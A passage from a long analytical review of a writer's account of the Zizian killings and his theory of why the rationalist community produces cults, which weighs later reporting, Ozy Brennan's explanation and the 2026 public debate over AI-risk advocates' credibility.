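The Pennsylvania case has changed most since Read wrote. *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) reports that in June 2026 prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with conspiracy and two counts of first-degree murder in her parents' deaths. The county's chief prosecutor said he was "very certain" that she was in the house and arranged the deaths, but he didn't claim to know who fired or who else was involved. Zajko denies the accusation. In an earlier court filing she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and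 then himself. She also faces a federal charge of lying to a Vermont gun dealer.

In California, Leatham and Dao are charged with attempting to murder Lind in 2022, in addition to the charge over Borhanian, according to Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for 'Zizian cult' murder case* (2025). In December 2025 a judge suspended the case against Dao because of doubts about Dao's fitness to stand trial, according to Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025). Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. The trial has been moved to January 2027. Snyder's case is separate.

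Federal prosecutors have charged LaSota with possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She faces no charge of killing anyone, and Fenton (2026) notes that her exact role in the group is unclear. She pleaded not guilty in November 2025 and called the prosecution part of a "genocide" against transgender people, The Banner reported. The following March, her lawyer told the judge that she had called him the head of an organized crime ring and had given her age as "Timeless". The judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation, according to Fenton (2026). By November she was preparing to represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

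She also faces state gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, along with Zajko and Blank. In Pennsylvania, she is charged with obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. Maryland police have said that Blank is under investigation for those killings. His lawyer argues that being with the others when police arrested him is not a reason to keep him in jail.

LaSota "eschews the term Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, her lawyers wrote in a filing quoted by the San Mateo Daily Journal. Read and most newspapers use both words.

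### Read's desk work and the reporting that followed

Read predicted that two to four long reported articles about the Zizians would appear within six months. At least four did. Wired published Evan Ratliff's *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* on February 21, 2025, and the Guardian, the Philadelphia Inquirer and the New York Times had published theirs by early July.

These articles largely support Read's outline of the events. His mistakes are mostly the kind writers make in a hurry. He calls the landlord Carl Lind instead of Curtis Lind, and the car a Honda Prius, though Toyota makes the Prius. His chronology seems to put Ziz's supposed death in 2021, but she faked the drowning in August 2022. He wrote that Ziz was still at large "as far as I know", which was correct at the time. She was arrested about two weeks later.

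Two other statements by Read are more serious because they could affect people's reputations and trials. He states as fact that one of the tenants, whom he identifies by an online name, stabbed Lind with the sword, which prosecutors still have to prove. He also puts Danielson at the scene, partly because Danielson's name was apparently on the lease. Danielson, who spoke to Rolling Stone in April 2026, reported breaking off contact with the group before the attack. The same month, Danielson was sentenced after pleading no contest to misdemeanor charges over the 2019 blockade. No report has linked Danielson to the later killings.

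The reporters also found much that Read hadn't come across in his reading. He starts the story in 2019, but Wired goes back to a plan to escape Bay Area rents by living on boats. Ziz and her friends bought an old tugboat for this and sailed it down from Alaska. They met Lind because he kept a boat in the same harbor, and he offered them his land when the tugboat became too much to maintain. Read describes them only as Lind's tenants.

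Wired's account of the CFAR protest is also fairer to both sides. A caller had led police to believe that the protesters were armed, and a group of children was staying at the same site. After the arrests, officers sent in a SWAT team because they thought they had seen a fifth protester with a hatchet, who turned out to be a maintenance worker. The protesters came to believe that CFAR's staff had deliberately set armed police on them, while people in masks and robes had frightened some guests. Read mentions the SWAT team but not the misunderstandings, so the police response looks either arbitrary or deserved, depending on the reader's sympathies.

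Read built most of his timeline from the writing of rationalists. He was quick, but he was also lucky that they had been documenting the group for years before the police connected the killings. For the claim that California police met Ziz after the attack on Lind and let her go, he quotes a blogger who was passing on what an acquaintance had heard from the police. The San Francisco Chronicle's reporters later established that officers had been in contact with her.

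## Why Read thinks rationalism produces cults, and how far the explanation holds

When Read asked why Rationalism tends to produce cults, "or at least cult-like clusters", he had the Zizians and several other groups in mind. He found the others in blog posts by former insiders and in a Bloomberg investigation. His theory is an attempt to identify what all these groups have in common.

### Leverage, MIRI and Michael Vassar

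In 2021 Zoe Curzi published a long account of her time at Leverage Research, an independent research organization on the edge of the Rationalist community. Her part of Leverage held group "debugging" sessions of two to six hours, in which colleagues tried to describe and then get rid of a "demon" that had entered their minds from a rival group. She wrote that people at Leverage "genuinely thought we were going to take over the US government".

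Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article for Asterisk, explains how researchers at Leverage ended up fighting demons. The group began with a theory of psychology called Connection Theory, which it hoped would show how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Staff drew charts of their own minds and practiced "belief reporting", resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone who reported, in a moment of irritation, that they didn't love their partner might end the relationship. When the theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers tried bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They first used "demon" as a metaphor for such a process, but many gradually came to take it literally. Even deciding who would pick up the groceries meant working around colleagues'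 beliefs about magic.

Curzi's essay prompted Jessica Taylor, the blogger who later recognized Bauckholt, to write about her own time at MIRI and CFAR. She described psychotic breaks that involved similar talk of demons, and people in power who "debugged" their subordinates. She also wrote that she and others had grown distant from family and old friends, who didn't understand how important the work was.

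Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the best-known Rationalist after Yudkowsky, replied by instead blaming a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI many years earlier. He wrote that Taylor had belonged to this circle. He said it saw ordinary society as hopelessly corrupt and tried to "jailbreak" people from it through grueling conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelic drugs. He said this had driven some people into psychosis. Taylor disputed his account in a follow-up post. Read didn't try to settle the matter and wrote that it all "kinda sounds pretty culty to me".

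The dispute matters to Read's theory because it concerns whether two of the movement's central institutions harmed their own staff, as Taylor says, or whether most of the harm came from a small circle that had turned against those institutions, as Alexander says. Alexander was defending his own community in a comment thread, so readers shouldn't treat his claims about Vassar as established.

### Bloomberg's reporting and CFAR's apology

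Read declined to endorse an anonymous website's accusations against MIRI, but he found Ellen Huet's Bloomberg reporting on sexual misconduct credible. Five women told Huet that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. The social scene overlapped heavily with the AI industry. Women who had reported abuse said the community had branded them as trouble and protected the men.

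One case involved Brent Dill, who volunteered and worked for CFAR and led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. In 2018 two people accused him of abusing them while they were in relationships with him. Both had been 19, and he was about twice their age. They said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sexual situations. A CFAR committee then circulated a summary of its investigation into earlier claims against Dill. The committee largely cleared him, described him as "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy" and praised his "sense of heroic responsibility". After an outcry, CFAR called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned Dill from its events. He did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

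The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, in which Harry argues that any disaster you could have prevented is your fault. The committee counted Dill's devotion to the cause in his favor when it should have asked what he had done. This mistake reflects worse on the movement than the demons do, because it happened at one of the movement's main institutions. But it is weak support for Read's theory, because people don't need a strange philosophy to protect a useful colleague. Churches and universities have done the same.

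### Read's argument

Read starts with LessWrong's description of the people who will like the site. They are curious, want to improve themselves and hope to work out the truth with others. They change their minds when the evidence is good, and they are "not afraid to reach weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid". He grants that each quality is good, but argues that together they describe a person "convinced of their own inadequacy", eager for friends and self-development, and "endlessly persuadable by sophistry".

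A conscientious Rationalist lacks two ordinary defenses. Most people are fairly comfortable with opinions they know are flawed, which Read thinks is necessary for a stable sense of self. They can also dismiss an argument by saying "that sounds nuts", without refuting it point by point. An ordinary office worker who was told that a rival team had put a demon in their head would laugh or call a doctor, whereas a conscientious Rationalist might ask for the evidence and spend hours discussing it.

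Read thinks that the movement has less to do with the Enlightenment than with the self-improvement schemes of California after the 1960s. He compares it to Scientology and to est, Werner Erhard's marathon seminars of the 1970s, and then, less fairly, to the Manson Family. He thinks they share a dubious program of self-improvement with enormous stakes, a lot of experimenting on oneself, and too much openness. He concedes that some groups under the Rationalist umbrella are what the name suggests, engineers who promote the scientific method. When he discussed the subject on Angry Planet in March 2025, the topics included "the danger of thought experiments".

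Part of this portrait is unfair. Wanting to reason better doesn't mean that you feel inadequate, any more than taking piano lessons does. LessWrong also asks people to change their minds for *compelling* arguments, and sophistry only looks compelling. But Read has a point, because nobody can reliably tell the two apart, so someone who resolves to follow good arguments will sometimes follow a bad one.

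The larger problem is that the theory is only about what kind of person joins a cult. Many people fit LessWrong's description and have never joined one.

### How common are these groups?

Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm. The rate depends on how many Rationalists there are, and people don't agree on who belongs. Counting only the 1,900 or so guests of CFAR's longer programs gives one group for every 320 people. A broader count might include the thousands of people who have answered the reader survey of Alexander's old blog, Slate Star Codex. A community of 6,000 would have one group per thousand people, and a community of 60,000 would have one per ten thousand.

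Even an agreed rate wouldn't show that Rationalism was the cause. You would also need a comparison group, such as people of the same age and with similar troubles who share houses in the same expensive cities but care about meditation, startups or radical politics, and you would have to search just as hard for abusive groups among them. Rationalists write so much about themselves that their disasters are unusually easy to find. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. Nobody has the figures to rule this out. Still, half a dozen is a lot if the community numbers only a few thousand, and it is reasonable to look for a cause.

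There is evidence both that the community attracts vulnerable people and that it makes people vulnerable. According to Huxiu's abridged Chinese translation, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), Duncan's long critical essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) cites a LessWrong survey in which nearly half of respondents reported depression. A survey of volunteers can't show whether the depression or the community came first. Brennan reports that most members of the bad groups were already mentally ill, traumatized, unemployed or barely able to pay rent. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often because their families had cut them off.

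But Leverage also made people dependent. It handled its researchers' housing, meals, transportation and even their mail, and some of them felt helpless after they left. Mike Blume, by contrast, was depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined Benton House, the first Rationalist group house, and he believed sincerely in the cause. He got better there and learned to program, and he now works as a programmer and gives to charity. He was exactly the kind of recruit Read describes, so what happened to such people must have depended a good deal on the group they joined.

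### Brennan's explanation

Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist, spoke to ten people connected with these groups, including Brennan's own former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. That makes Brennan an interested party, but people in a community wary of outsiders were willing to talk to a fellow Rationalist.

Brennan's explanation starts with Yudkowsky's early essays, the Sequences, which give some readers the false impression that an art of thinking will solve their problems and place them in the small elite that shapes humanity's future. These readers arrive hoping for a trustworthy authority to remake them. They find ordinary people whose tricks could have come from an introductory statistics course or a good therapy workbook, and some keep looking. Brennan doesn't think Yudkowsky wants to run a cult, and notes that he stays out of community-building and surrounds himself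 with people who disagree with him.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their own group's beliefs did the damage, though scholars of abusive groups often treat such beliefs as an excuse for control. At Black Lotus, Dill taught that people always act from hidden selfish motives. One interviewee thought this did more harm than the drugs or the sexual violations, because it took so long to trust anyone again. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing your goals even if you have to break rules. Someone who does both can do a lot of damage if one of their beliefs is false.

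So far Brennan's account is close to Read's, but it differs on how people come to hold the false belief. Read describes a Rationalist who is open to everyone, while Brennan describes one who has stopped trusting experts, can't do better alone, and looks for somebody wiser. Taylor told Brennan that such people "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Brennan's account fits Dill's followers better than Read's does, since they were open only to Dill's arguments.

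The fear of AI makes this worse. Ordinary jobs seem pointless if humanity is about to die out. Many people who feel this way lack the skills for AI safety work, so they attach themselves to any project that seems likely to help. Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. Dill persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and consequentialist reasoning then justified any sacrifice to cheer him up.

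Brennan's most original observation is that members of the bad groups talked endlessly about psychology and each other, while groups with a task in the outside world did better. One person remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed a selfish intention to let down one's comrades. At Leverage, the team starting a cryptocurrency stayed more functional than the teams that spent ten hours at a time debugging one another. CFAR mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped techniques that didn't seem to help.

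Isolation removed the remaining checks. Leverage's teams kept their research secret even from each other. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask several others what they thought and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

The contrast between Leverage's teams is better evidence than anything in Read's essay, because one organization recruited them all and they still turned out differently. It isn't conclusive, since steadier people may have chosen the practical projects, and Rationalists may overrate the power of ideas, including their own. Brennan is also too sure about the Zizians. After calling any account of them "inherently speculative", Brennan says that they attacked their landlord and fought the police "really actually because" of their decision theory. Prosecutors allege a motive for Lind's murder that has nothing to do with that theory.

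The two writers also suggest different remedies. Read's theory implies that Rationalists should say "that sounds nuts" more often. Brennan doesn't want them to stop acting on odd conclusions, because that habit also led them to worry early about COVID and AI. Brennan instead advises them to keep friends outside the group, to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to put less trust in long chains of abstract reasoning, particularly those that end in hurting someone. Brennan also suggests "ethical injunctions", rules against committing certain acts however good the argument for them looks. These would supply the defense that Read thinks Rationalists lack, but only in the cases where an error would do the most harm.

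### Earlier warnings from inside

Rationalists had made a large part of Read's argument years before he did. In a 2009 LessWrong post, "Reason as memetic immune disorder", Phil Goetz observed that people who grow up in a religion learn not to act on its more extreme commands, while converts often take them literally. He suggested that reasoning can destroy this learned immunity, because someone who accepts a bad idea and insists on consistency will act on everything it implies.

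Alexander reached a similar conclusion in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2013). He had read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and found it convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then Velikovsky's replies to them. He concluded that in a field he didn't know, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true, and that most people are right to ignore arguments they can't answer. Read says that this kind of dismissal is "anathema to the rationalist project". That is too strong, because one of the movement's most popular writers had defended it.

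In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" (2007), Yudkowsky gave a different warning from Read's. He argued that any group with a cause, even a good one, slides toward cultishness unless its members keep working against it. If he is right, ordinary group psychology is enough to explain the cults, without a special Rationalist personality. These warnings were public, but they didn't prevent what happened at Leverage.

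"The TESCREAL Bundle", from Read's reading list, treats the danger as much wider than a few small groups. The acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres argues that people who believe they are securing a future paradise could justify almost any harm to people alive now. In Asterisk's reply, Brennan says that Torres mistakes shared assumptions for shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it have blood on their hands.

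Brennan concedes that there is a danger, because Rationalists and effective altruists act on some of their ethical conclusions, while academic ethicists mostly ignore theirs in daily life. Brennan says nearly all of them "get off the crazy train" before they do anything monstrous, although they can't give a principled reason for stopping where they do. Brennan's later article is about people who didn't stop.

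### The charge returns in 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than a hundred million views within a day, according to Duncan. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and estimated the chance at more than one in ten within ten years. Coxon had spent formative years among Rationalists in London, and writers began asking what sort of community these warnings came from.

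Josh Marshall called the popular versions of Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism "absurd and nonsensical" in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. It gave him pause that so many of the people predicting doom belonged to that world, but he added that AI could be dangerous anyway. Rao (2026), a blogger who had been friendly with the community for nearly 20 years, wrote in *EA Safety* that he had thought it mostly harmless but now considered it too consequential to ignore. Gyges (2026) made the crudest criticism in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, calling everyone else in AI safety "a smokescreen" for Yudkowsky's circle. Gyges ignores how far the field has spread beyond Yudkowsky.

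Duncan makes the most careful case. He describes a ceremony with a choir in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people, some of whom worked for AI organizations, watched the chandeliers go dark one by one. The organizer told them in a breaking voice, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The ceremony supports Read's comparison with religious movements, but it wasn't coercive, since people could go home afterward. Duncan worries more about the friendships, love affairs and funding that connect the organizations now asking for the public's trust. According to Huxiu's summary, he thinks the people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. He wants them to declare their interests, independent researchers to repeat their work, and outsiders to oversee it.

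Alexander objected to this style of argument, although he was answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, not Marshall or Duncan. He accused Pinker of promoting claims that people worried about AI can't be trusted because they lead "unconventional lifestyles". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) apologized for any offense but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and said that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person.

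Alexander (2026) then argued, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that each generation of AI has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. The record supports his first point. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome simple failures of arithmetic, and they now solve famous problems in mathematics. But a machine more intelligent than people is dangerous only if it also has harmful aims, or serves someone who does, and if nobody can stop it. In late November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) was still mocking the extinction scenario that Alexander had helped to write, and Alexander's odds of between one in five and one in three.

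These people's conduct matters to whether they should be trusted with power, which is a separate question from whether they are right about AI. A CFAR committee went easy on a man partly because he was an ally, and anyone who lets the same network judge the safety of its friends' AI systems should worry about the same favoritism. That is a reason to adopt Duncan's safeguards, which would make sense for any industry that inspects itself, but not to distrust a safety researcher who had nothing to do with CFAR.

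On the second question, the sex lives of Berkeley rationalists have no bearing on whether an AI system will resist being switched off. Read blurs this a little by using the belief in a coming superintelligence as his main example of strange reasoning. Still, the community's habits matter somewhat when a claim rests on judgment alone, as Hubinger's estimate of one in ten does. If forty people who read the same essays and go to the same parties all give similar odds, an outsider learns much less from them than from forty independent experts.
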